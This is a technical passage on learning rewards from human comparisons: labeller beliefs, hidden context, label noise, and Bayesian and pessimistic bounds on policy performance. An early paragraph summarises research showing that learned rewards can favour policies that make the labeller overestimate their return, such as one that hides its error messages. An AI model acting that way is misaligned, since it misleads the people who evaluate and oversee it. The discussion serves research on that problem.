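Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a labeller who sees only some observations o of a trajectory and fills in the rest from a belief. Write B(τ | o) for the probability that the labeller assigns to trajectory τ after seeing o, and G(τ) for its true return. The labeller then values what they saw at

G_obs(o) = Σ_τ B(τ | o) G(τ),

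and the probability of each label is a logistic function of the difference between two such values. This labeller has the right goal but may be wrong about what happened.

Suppose the delivery robot tries P and Q, and a labeller at the depot compares them. The labeller can count parcels but can't see collisions, and assumes every run has the same number of collisions. To this labeller, P seems better by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, although Q is actually better by 0.8. With β = 1, this labeller prefers P 83% of the time, whereas a labeller who saw everything would prefer P 31% of the time.

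A learner that takes the label at face value concludes that the reward lies less than 26.6 degrees below the delivery axis. Q is best under 70% of the rewards consistent with the ranking of A, B and C. Adding the label excludes the true reward, which lies at 36.9 degrees, and leaves only rewards under which P is best. The learner can't detect the error from the labels, because they are all consistent with one another.

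Lang and colleagues prove that if each trajectory always produces the same observations, a standard learner recovers G_obs instead of G, up to a constant, even with unlimited comparisons. The learned reward therefore favours the policy that looks best to the labeller on average. If that policy isn't optimal, it must differ from the optimal one in at least one of two ways. It may lead the labeller to overestimate its return more than the optimal policy does, as when a software installer hides its error messages. Or it may sacrifice return to avoid being underestimated, as when the installer fills the log with details that the user doesn't want.

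Modelling the labeller's belief can repair some of this damage. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the optimal policy, while a version given the belief found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Ambiguity can remain even when the belief is known. Their theorem shows that two return functions produce identical labels if the difference between them has the same average under the labeller's belief for every observation. The labeller at the depot is an extreme case. They assume the same number of collisions whatever they see, so the weight on collisions never affects their choice and can't be recovered from their labels.

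### Labellers who want different things

Most preference datasets combine labels from many people without recording who gave which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the learner's input, including the labeller's identity, mood and instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry learner ranks the alternatives by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an alternative beats another one drawn at random. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the learner can give each alternative any score.

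Suppose all of the robot's users gain 1 from each delivery, but 70% lose 0.4 from each collision and the other 30%, who work in the corridors, lose 5. The majority slightly prefer P to Q (3.4 against 3), but P is much worse than Q for the minority (−15 against 3). Averaged over all users, P is worth about −2.1 and Q is worth 3.

| Borda count, labels without noise | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Only P and Q in the dataset | 70% | 30% |
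| All five outcomes in the dataset | 70% | 82.5% |

When P and Q are the only outcomes, the learner follows the majority and ranks P first. Adding A, B and C puts Q above P, even though everyone likes all three less than Q. The majority rank Q second out of five and the minority rank P last, so the extra comparisons give some information about how strongly people feel. But the learner's ranking of P and Q now depends on which other runs are in the dataset.

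Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They also point out that giving less weight to strong feelings has advantages, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Differences of this kind are common in labels for chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators diverged on 39% of answer pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Reward models can hide this disagreement. One leading model of the time gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 84% when the annotators agreed, and still gave it 76% when most of them had called a tie. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human judgements often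 form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around one average.

### Random errors and shared errors

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify when hidden context does no harm. If a labeller's estimate of each outcome is its average utility plus an independent error, drawn from the same distribution for every outcome, then under mild conditions the learned scores rank the outcomes correctly. The labeller at the depot violates this assumption because they overrate a run by 0.6 for every collision beyond the number they assume, so their error is always larger for P than for Q.

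The next table shows how often a majority vote correctly favours Q over P, assuming β = 1 and independent labels.

| Labels collected | Labellers see everything | Labellers can't see collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 17% |
| 5 | 82% | 4% |
| 25 | 98% | less than 0.01% |

In the middle column, correct labels outnumber mistakes in one direction, so the majority is more likely to be right as labels accumulate. In the last column, most labels share the same mistake, so collecting more makes a wrong verdict more likely.

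A Bayesian learner becomes more confident in the same way. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between the true reward and (1, 0), which counts only deliveries, and β = 1. The two comparisons that rank A, B and C favour the true reward by 1.2 to 1, but each label preferring P to Q is 2.8 times as probable under (1, 0). Combined with those two comparisons, one such label puts the odds at 2.3 to 1 in favour of (1, 0), five put them at about 150 to 1, and ten at about 28,000 to 1.

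Brown, Goo and colleagues tested how well T-REX works when some labels are wrong. For the simulated Hopper robot, they ranked the demonstrations correctly, then swapped neighbours at random. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. These conditions were favourable because the swaps were random and at first reversed only demonstrations next to each other in the ranking.

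They also asked crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, collecting six labels for each pair. They used the most common answer and dropped pairs where the answers tied or the most common one was "not sure". As in the earlier Atari results, each T-REX score comes from the best of three trained policies.

| Game | Labels matching the true order | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, true ranking |
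|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |

The paper's text gives an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Accuracy doesn't predict success very well, since T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with 63% accuracy and failed on Pong with almost 80%. It had already failed on Hero with a perfect ranking, so the crowd labels can't be the only cause of its failure there.

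The accuracy figures also don't show whether the workers' errors were independent or came from a shared misunderstanding of the game. If six workers were each right 55% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, excluding ties. A group with a shared misunderstanding could have the same majority accuracy, but hiring more workers would improve it only for the first group.

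### How consistent labellers are

Recent studies suggest that two people comparing language-model answers agree roughly 75% to 80% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without a language model's help matched earlier human labels in 76% to 81% of pairs, depending on the type of comparison.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If each person has a settled preference and departs from it at random, 68% agreement means they follow it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which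 close comparisons are noisier.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that people always have a settled preference. They studied ratings of single items on a 100-point scale, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated similar material at least 15 points apart. Ratings were inconsistent in 19.9% of cases in one dataset and 35.7% in another. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 35.7% figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts behind it differed in how harmful they were. Among the equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

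More worryingly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale itself, because if most prompts are harmful, random answers pull the average down towards the middle. Even then, averaging over more annotators like these would not remove the shift. The study leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the resulting reward model.

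High agreement doesn't show that labels are accurate, either. With β = 1, two labellers who can't see collisions agree about P and Q 72% of the time, while two who see everything agree only 57% of the time. The first pair see a large difference in deliveries, which the second pair have to weigh against the collisions. A designer who chose the pair that agreed more often would keep the first pair, whose labels are usually wrong.

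### Comparing poor runs with each other

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two terrible runs are as easy to tell apart as two excellent ones with the same gap in return. People may find one comparison harder than the other, but the evidence on this is indirect.

Gross mistakes can make poor runs easier to judge. Knox and colleagues designed their van game so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to identify the best, a situation they consider typical of many tasks. This was a design aim, so it doesn't show how accurate the labels were.

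Other studies suggest that comparisons become difficult when neither option is clearly good. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), annotators struggled to choose between two images when they could recognize neither. Participants in *FARPLS* (2024), who compared robot trajectories, had trouble choosing criteria and noticing details in the videos. Some also found labeling similar runs of the same simple task tiring. The crowd workers in the Atari experiment compared only poor play, so their accuracy can't show whether good play would have been easier to rank. In a direct test, the same people would compare pairs of poor runs and pairs of good runs, with equal gaps in return.

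Poor runs are probably easy to compare when one contains an obvious fault that the other lacks, and harder to compare when they fail in different ways. But the learner can infer more about trade-offs from the harder comparisons. For the delivery robot, ranking C above a run with three deliveries and four collisions would settle the choice between P and Q. However, the two runs' returns differ by only 0.4, so a labeller with β = 1 who sees everything gets this comparison right 60% of the time, and the labeller at the depot gets it right 31% of the time.

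## How bounds on a policy's performance are computed

Suppose the delivery robot has learned a policy that produces Q, and its user wants to know how good the policy is before the robot enters the corridors. Ordinary evaluation would run the policy and add up the rewards. Here nobody observes any rewards, so the learner can only count deliveries and collisions and work out what they might be worth. High-confidence policy evaluation gives the answer as a bound, a number that the policy's true performance should reach with a stated probability. Brown, Coleman and colleagues define the task as finding a function ĝ such that

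Pr( g(π, R*) ≥ ĝ(π, D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here π is the policy under evaluation, R* is the true reward, D is the data, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The performance measure g is usually the return. The bound ĝ may depend on D but not on R*. A very negative ĝ would satisfy the definition but be useless, so a good bound must also be tight.

### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum bound the policy loss from above. Their method takes any policy π, wherever it came from, and has four steps.

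1. Draw N reward functions from the Bayesian IRL posterior.
2. Under each sampled reward, find the best achievable return and subtract the return of π. This gives N possible policy losses.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

The brackets mean "round up". The user chooses α, the quantile of the loss to be bounded, known in finance as the Value-at-Risk. The number z depends on the confidence level 1 − δ and is 1.645 for 95%.

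With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the method reports the 961st smallest loss. The 950th would be the obvious choice, but each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the posterior's 0.95 quantile. The number that do so varies around 950 with a standard deviation of 6.89, so the 950th loss is too small about half the time. (The normal approximation is off by one place here. The exact binomial probability first reaches 95% at the 962nd loss.)

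The quantile α sets how much of the posterior the bound covers, while the confidence level accounts only for the error from using a finite sample. That error is easy to reduce by drawing more samples. With 100,000 samples, k is 95,113, barely above the 95,000 that corresponds to the 0.95 quantile. Neither percentage accounts for the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

Step 1 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible weights. At each step of the walk, the algorithm proposes a small change to the weights. It accepts the change if the new weights are more probable under the posterior, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new weights' posterior probability divided by the current weights'. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum took 10,000 steps and discarded the first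 100. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so they kept only every 20th of the rest, which left 495 samples.

### Tests with optimal demonstrations

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random 9 by 9 grid worlds. Each square had one of eight terrain features, whose weights they drew at random, and each move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. The demonstrations were optimal, and the learner assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (β = 100). In the comparison below, the policies under evaluation came from a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The hit rate is the share of trials in which the true loss was below the bound.

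| 95% confidence bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 Value-at-Risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 Value-at-Risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Hoeffding-style bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

The Hoeffding-style bound, from Syed and Schapire, limits how far the average feature counts of a set of demonstrations can differ by chance from the demonstrator's true average. This method would need 23,146 demonstrations to give the bound of 0.94 that the sampling method gives with one.

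This comparison is easy to win. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, and a bound of 142.59, or even 47.53, is uninformative. The hit rates are more informative, but they only show that the computation works when its assumptions hold, because the true rewards came from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior. With noisy demonstrations, the hit rate also depended on the choice of β.

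A second baseline, which is harder to beat, assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. The loss of π is then w · (μ_E − μ(π)), where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. The worst possible w puts all its weight on the feature with the largest difference, so that difference is an upper bound on the loss. The Value-at-Risk bounds were often about four times tighter. If the demonstrator is poor, the baseline's bound can be wrong. For example, a policy that matched the delivery operator's average feature counts would get a bound of zero, although its true loss is 2.67.

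In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one 100-step demonstration in which a car changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They then evaluated three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-Risk bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
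| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The Value-at-Risk bounds rank the policies correctly. The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver's preference for one lane creates a larger difference in feature counts than any number of crashes. The posterior avoids this mistake because the demonstrator's actions make it unlikely that lane choice matters that much.

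Steps 1 and 2 take the most computation because both require solving a decision problem for every reward. This is quick on a small grid, but in a video game each solution requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues avoid this computation with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which infers a posterior distribution over rewards instead of learning a single reward as T-REX does. The likelihood is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the labels, so evaluating a candidate reward requires only the returns of the labelled trajectories. For a deep network, however, computing those returns would still require passing every frame of every demonstration through the network for each candidate.

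The algorithm therefore trains most of the network once and then freezes it. The frozen part converts a state s into 64 numbers, φ(s), and the reward is their weighted sum, w · φ(s). Only the 64 weights w, which form the last layer, vary from sample to sample. The algorithm can therefore compute Φ, the sum of φ(s) along a trajectory, once for each demonstration. The demonstration's return is w · Φ, so with 12 demonstrations, testing a candidate w takes about 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

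Training the frozen part on the ranking alone could fit a few dozen labels too closely and miss features that matter to the user. Brown, Coleman and colleagues add four tasks that need no labels: inferring the action between two successive states, predicting the next state, estimating how many steps separate two states, and reconstructing the image. Each task trains the features to capture different information about the game. In tests on five Atari games, policies trained with these tasks alone scored zero in Enduro and did badly in Beam Rider, while those trained with the ranking as well did well in all five.

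Evaluating a policy is equally cheap. The researchers run the policy 100 times and average its feature counts to get Φ_π. If the matrix W has one sampled weight vector in each row, then

W Φ_π

lists the policy's return under every sampled reward. The 5% bound is the value below which the lowest 5% of this list fall.

With 66 labels, a laptop produced 100,000 sampled rewards in about 5 minutes. Ordinary Bayesian IRL needs more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics processor for each sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. Brown, Coleman and colleagues used the faster method to bound the returns of Atari policies.

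In this form, Bayesian REX saves computation but bounds a policy's return, not its loss. Bounding the loss would require finding the best policy under each sampled reward, which again means solving a decision problem for each sample.

### Bounds for the delivery robot

The delivery example is small enough to compute both kinds of bound exactly. Suppose that the ranking of A, B and C is free of noise and that the prior is uniform over directions. The posterior is then uniform over the directions that the ranking allows. If θ is the angle below the delivery axis, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees, and the weights are (cos θ, −sin θ). The returns are

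P: 5 cos θ − 4 sin θ

Q: 3 cos θ.

Over this range, cos θ and sin θ both average 2/π, or 0.637. The mean return is therefore (5 − 4) × 0.637 = 0.64 for P and 3 × 0.637 = 1.91 for Q. Both returns fall as θ grows, so the lowest 5% come from the last 5% of the angles. The bound is the return at 85.5 degrees, where the cosine is 0.0785 and the sine is 0.9969:

P: 5 × 0.0785 − 4 × 0.9969 = −3.60

Q: 3 × 0.0785 = 0.24.

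The same reasoning gives the other figures in the table, where the loss is measured against the better of P and Q under each reward.

| Outcome | Mean return | 5% bound on return | True return | 95% bound on loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.00 | −1.84 | 0.4 | 2.83 | 2.0 |
| P | 0.64 | −3.60 | 1.6 | 3.83 | 0.8 |
| Q | 1.91 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 0.0 |

All six bounds hold for this user. P has a higher mean return than C but a much lower bound, so a cautious user choosing between them would keep C, the operator's best run. Q has the best figures in every column.

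Q's lower bound on return and upper bound on loss come from different rewards. Its return is lowest when the user cares almost only about collisions. Q is still the best outcome under that reward, but even a perfect run earns almost nothing, so a low bound on return doesn't mean that a better policy exists. Q's loss is highest when the user cares almost only about deliveries, because P would deliver two more parcels.

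These results depend heavily on the assumption that the labels are noise-free. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the value Bayesian REX uses for Atari, every direction keeps some probability after three labels. The mean return drops to 0.39 for P and 1.17 for Q, and the 5% bound drops to −6.2 for P and −2.5 for Q. Q still looks safer, but its bound is close to its worst possible return of −3.

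In their Atari implementation, Brown, Coleman and colleagues exclude any reward under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. They argue that this only shifts the range of learned returns, which is true if some feature adds the same amount to every run. The delivery robot has no such feature, so the same rule would be dangerous here. Requiring A to have a return of at least zero would limit θ to at most 18.4 degrees, which rules out the true reward and every other reward under which Q is best. With noise-free labels, the 5% bound for P would rise to 3.56, more than twice P's true return.

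### Confidence sets and pessimism

A Bayesian bound holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use no prior in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They build a region that should contain the true reward weights whatever their values, assuming a linear reward, known features and Bradley–Terry labels with β = 1.

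Their algorithm first finds the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ, which make the observed labels most probable. It then needs to know how far the true weights w* could be from ŵ, which depends on the comparisons. Let x be the difference between the features of the two options in a comparison. The matrix Σ is the average of x xᵀ over all n comparisons, and the length of a vector u in the norm it defines is

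‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀ Σ u).

This norm counts an error heavily if it lies in a direction that the comparisons tested often, and lightly if they hardly tested it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ f, where f = C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB² ).

Here d is the number of weights, B is the maximum length of w*, C is an unspecified constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The factor κ equals 1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{−LB}), where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around ŵ, narrow in well-tested directions and wide in the others.

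The algorithm gives each policy the lowest return that any weights in the ellipsoid would give it, and then chooses the policy with the highest of these values. Writing μ(π) for the policy's average features and v for any fixed reference vector, the pessimistic value is

(μ(π) − v) · ŵ − f ‖(Σ + λI)^{−1/2} (μ(π) − v)‖₂.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's loss is at most

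C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB² ) · ‖(Σ + λI)^{−1/2} (μ(π*) − v)‖₂,

where π* is the best policy. The first factor shrinks as labels accumulate. The last is the data-dependent norm, which says how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. The labelled options need not include the best policy, so the theorem can apply when every demonstration is poor, provided that their differences cover the right directions.

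To compute the norm for P and Q, we treat each run as one option, use C as the reference, set λ to zero, and ignore a further condition that the weights sum to zero. The differences in the three comparisons are (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Q differs from C by (1, −2), which has length √6, or about 2.4, in this norm. P differs from C by (3, 2), which has length √38, or about 6.2. P's penalty is therefore about 2.5 times as large as Q's, because none of the comparisons between the operator's runs involved a tradeoff between deliveries and collisions.

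If ŵ has length 1 and points 45 degrees below the delivery axis, the estimated gain over C is 2.12 for Q and 0.71 for P. Q is worth choosing over C if f is below 0.87, and P only if f is below 0.11. If f is above 0.87, the algorithm keeps C.

The theorem also holds when any other policy replaces π* in both places. If that policy is also the reference, the norm is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference with probability 1 − δ. A learner that uses its best demonstration as the reference is therefore guaranteed, with that probability, to do at least as well as that demonstration, even if it has no useful guarantee about the optimum.

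However, the theorem does not give a practical number. For the delivery robot, L is 6.4 and 1/κ is about 600, so even if C were 1, f would fall below 0.87 only after about 2.4 million labels. The theorem is more useful for choosing which comparisons to collect than for judging how far to trust the robot.

Zhu and colleagues also show why pessimism helps, using a problem with four actions. In this problem, maximizing the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of labels n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An option that appears in very few comparisons can get the highest estimated reward through a lucky label, and a learner that ignores uncertainty will choose it. For neural networks, they note that their algorithm may be impossible to implement directly, and they suggest approximations such as keeping the new policy close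 to the original one.

### Ensembles and dropout

When computing a posterior is impractical, engineers often train several reward networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Such an ensemble needs no new mathematics, but the differences come from the randomness of training and may have little to do with the range of rewards that fit the data. Suppose five learners each fit a linear reward of length 1 to the ranking of A, B and C. The best fit is unique, so all five arrive at 45 degrees and the ensemble shows no uncertainty, although the ranking allows a range of 90 degrees. Training each learner on a random resample of the labels restores some variation, since a learner trained only on "B above A" would put all its weight on deliveries. Deep networks usually differ more, because their random starting points affect what they predict for unfamiliar states.

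Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and gets different predictions from it by switching off random weights. For the delivery robot, suppose the learner has found the true weights and switches each one off with probability one half. P's return is then 1.6, 4.0, −2.4 or 0, each a quarter of the time. This spread stays the same however many labels the learner has seen, whereas a posterior would narrow with more labels. Brown, Coleman and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Osband that makes this objection, and conclude that dropout sometimes works in practice but is not a sound approximation to Bayesian inference.

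In the Atari tests, the ensemble estimator used five T-REX networks, and the dropout estimator used 50 random masks on the last layer. For each game, the table compares the 5% bound for the best of four partly trained policies with the bound for a policy that never presses a button and always scores zero.

| Game | Ensemble, trained policy | Ensemble, idle policy | Dropout, trained policy | Dropout, idle policy |
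|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −304 | −5,644 | 11 | −3,386 |
| Breakout | −2,140 | −95,987 | 29 | 3,912 |
| Enduro | 270 | −3,876 | 422 | 850 |
| Seaquest | −837 | −28,210 | 214 | 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 9 | −312 | 16 | −9 |

The ensemble gave the idle policy the lower bound in all five games, while dropout did so in only two. The ensemble was less reliable at ranking policies that played. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, its bound for the best of the four trained policies was lower than its bound for the worst. Its quantiles are also hard to interpret. They come from scoring 100 separate runs with each of five networks, so they mix uncertainty about the reward with chance variation between runs.

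### Choosing a policy for its bound

A bound can help choose a policy as well as evaluate one. Brown and Niekum tried a simple version of this on a small grid. They started with the policy that was best under the most likely reward and repeatedly changed its action in one state, each time making the change that most reduced the 0.99 Value-at-Risk. The single demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much, and the final policy avoided red more strictly than the starting policy.

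Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) explain in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* why this approach doesn't scale. Finding the policy with the best Value-at-Risk is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Value-at-Risk also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. Their method, BROIL, instead uses the conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), which for a continuous posterior is the average return over the worst share of rewards. For the delivery robot with noise-free labels, the average over the worst 5% is −3.80 for P and 0.12 for Q.

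BROIL chooses the policy that maximizes

λ · (mean performance) + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

where λ now runs from 0 for a user who cares only about the bad cases to 1 for one who cares only about the average. Given a set of sampled rewards, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The variables are the policy's discounted visits to each state and action, plus one number σ that marks where the tail begins. For any fixed policy,

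CVaR = the largest value over σ of [ σ − E[max(0, σ − performance)] / (1 − α) ].

The program chooses the policy and σ together. It requires known transition probabilities and a finite number of states and actions. A successor, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), optimizes the same objective by gradually adjusting a policy's parameters, so it also works with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

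The user can choose the measure of performance, and the choice can change the policy. If the measure is return, Q beats P for every λ. If it is policy loss and λ is 0, the best policy chooses at random, following P on about 31% of runs and Q on the rest. This cuts the average loss over the worst 5% of rewards from 1.84 for Q alone to 1.28, because it hedges against the possibility that the user cares mostly about deliveries. Under the user's true reward, its average return is 0.25 per run lower than Q's. A robust policy for a user who worries about regret may therefore include four collisions on almost a third of its runs.

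### Large reward models

Recent work applies the same ideas to reward models that use large language models to score written answers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, finds that ensembles are the most common approach. To save computation, many researchers use one pretrained language model for the whole ensemble and train only the small scoring layers on top of it. An answer's score r is the average of the layers' outputs, and its uncertainty u is their standard deviation. The interval runs from r − bu to r + bu, where the designer sets b.

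The researchers check these intervals against preference labels. A useful model often places the preferred answer's interval entirely above the other answer's, and rarely does the reverse. Their results suggest that the language model's size and starting point matter more than anything else they varied. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, and the researchers think that work would have done better with models already trained to predict rewards.

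Another approach is the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to an existing reward model without retraining. The curvature matrix for a whole language model would be too large to store, so the method covers only a final layer of about 512 parameters. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples given at test time, so it can adapt to a new user's preferences without further training.

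Averaging the lower ends of the intervals around each answer's score gives a very cautious lower bound on a policy's performance, because it assumes that every score is too high by its full margin at once. Separate intervals can also hide a ranking that the labels determine. With noise-free labels, A's possible returns run from −3 to 1 and B's from −3 to 2. The intervals overlap almost entirely, yet B is better than A under every reward consistent with the labels, because both runs have three collisions and the collision penalty cancels when their returns are compared. Bayesian REX keeps this information because it computes both returns from the same sampled weights.

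Another weakness of methods that vary only the last layer, including Bayesian REX, is that they ignore uncertainty in the features, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. If the frozen layers have discarded the difference between a parcel delivered gently and one thrown at the door, every sampled reward gives the two the same score, and the bound does not reflect the lost information.

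## When a stated confidence level can be believed

The 5% bound on Q's return was 0.24, so a designer might tell the user, with 95% confidence, that the robot's runs will be worth at least 0.24. The 95% could describe the accuracy of the computer's sampling, the share of plausible rewards under which the promise holds, or how often such promises come true. Users usually want the last of these, but most methods calculate something else.

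### Three meanings of 95 per cent

*Sampling confidence* is the probability that the reported bound, estimated from a finite number of sampled rewards, is on the safe side of the posterior's true quantile. *Posterior probability* is the share of the posterior under which the bound holds, if the model is right. *Hit rate* is how often the bound holds for the true reward across repeated runs of the whole procedure, each with new tasks or new data.

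| Method | Sampling confidence | Posterior probability | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum | 95%, from a formula | 95% or 99%, as the user chooses | measured in simulations |
| Bayesian REX | no correction | 95% | not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues' confidence set | not needed | none | guaranteed under its assumptions, but with an unspecified constant |
| Ensembles and dropout | no correction | none | no guarantee |

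If users' rewards are drawn at random from the prior and their labels follow the likelihood, a 95% posterior bound holds for 95% of users on average. It need not hold 95% of the time for any particular user. With noise-free labels, every user whose reward lies between 0 and 90 degrees below the delivery axis ranks A, B and C in the same order, so all of them receive the same lower bound of 0.24 for Q. That bound is true only for users whose angle is less than 85.5 degrees. A user at 88 degrees gets just 0.10 from Q, and repeating the procedure for that user gives the same false bound every time.

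The average also depends on the prior. Suppose the robot works in a hospital where users care mostly about collisions and their rewards are spread evenly between 60 and 90 degrees. The bound then fails for 4.5 of those 30 degrees, so its hit rate is 85%, although the posterior probability is still 95%.

### From samples to the posterior

The formula for sampling confidence treats the sampled rewards as independent, but each step of the random walk starts from the last one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues list three assumptions behind their Atari bounds: good features, accurate preferences, and rapid mixing, which means that the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started.

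The number of samples alone doesn't show that the sampling error is small, because that error also depends on how well the walk mixes. For most games, the walk took 200,000 steps, of which the first 5,000 were discarded, with a step size of 0.005 in each of 64 dimensions. If the labels ruled nothing out and the walk accepted every step, about 2,500 steps would carry as much information as one independent draw. The remaining 195,000 steps would then be equivalent to about 77 draws, and the 5% bound would depend on the lowest four. Real labels narrow the region the walk has to cover, which helps, but they also make it reject steps, so the true number of equivalent draws could be higher or lower.

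### The rationality parameter

To test how the hit rate depends on β, Brown and Niekum repeated their grid-world experiment with demonstrators who took the best action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. For values of β above 1 and up to 10, the 0.95 Value-at-Risk bounds held in nearly every world and were tighter than the feature-count bound. At β = 50, the Value-at-Risk bounds were often too low.

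With four actions, one of which is best, these demonstrators choose the best action 85% of the time, including the times they pick it at random, and make each particular mistake 5% of the time. The odds of the best action against a given mistake are therefore 17 to 1, no matter how bad the mistake is. In the softmax model the odds are e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in Q-value between the two actions, so they grow exponentially with Δ.

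| Cost of the mistake, Δ | Actual odds | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 17 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 3.3 million to 1 |

No single β fits both rows. At β = 50, one slip that lowers the return by 0.3 is so improbable under the true reward that the posterior moves to rewards under which the slip was sensible, and the bound is then computed from those wrong rewards.

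Brown and Niekum removed repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that frequent repeats could distort the likelihood. This may have given the demonstrator's slips more weight. If a demonstrator takes the right action in a square nine times and a wrong one once, the learner counts each action once. Repeats must have been common, since the demonstrations lasted 100 steps on a grid of 81 squares.

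Two details make β harder to choose in practice. Brown and Niekum note that earlier studies of expert demonstrators used values from 25 to 500, so a designer who followed that convention would miss the range that worked here. The bounds also became tighter as β increased, so the results that looked most precise came from a setting that often failed. The researchers could see the failures because they knew the true rewards. They leave tuning β for a particular demonstrator to future work.

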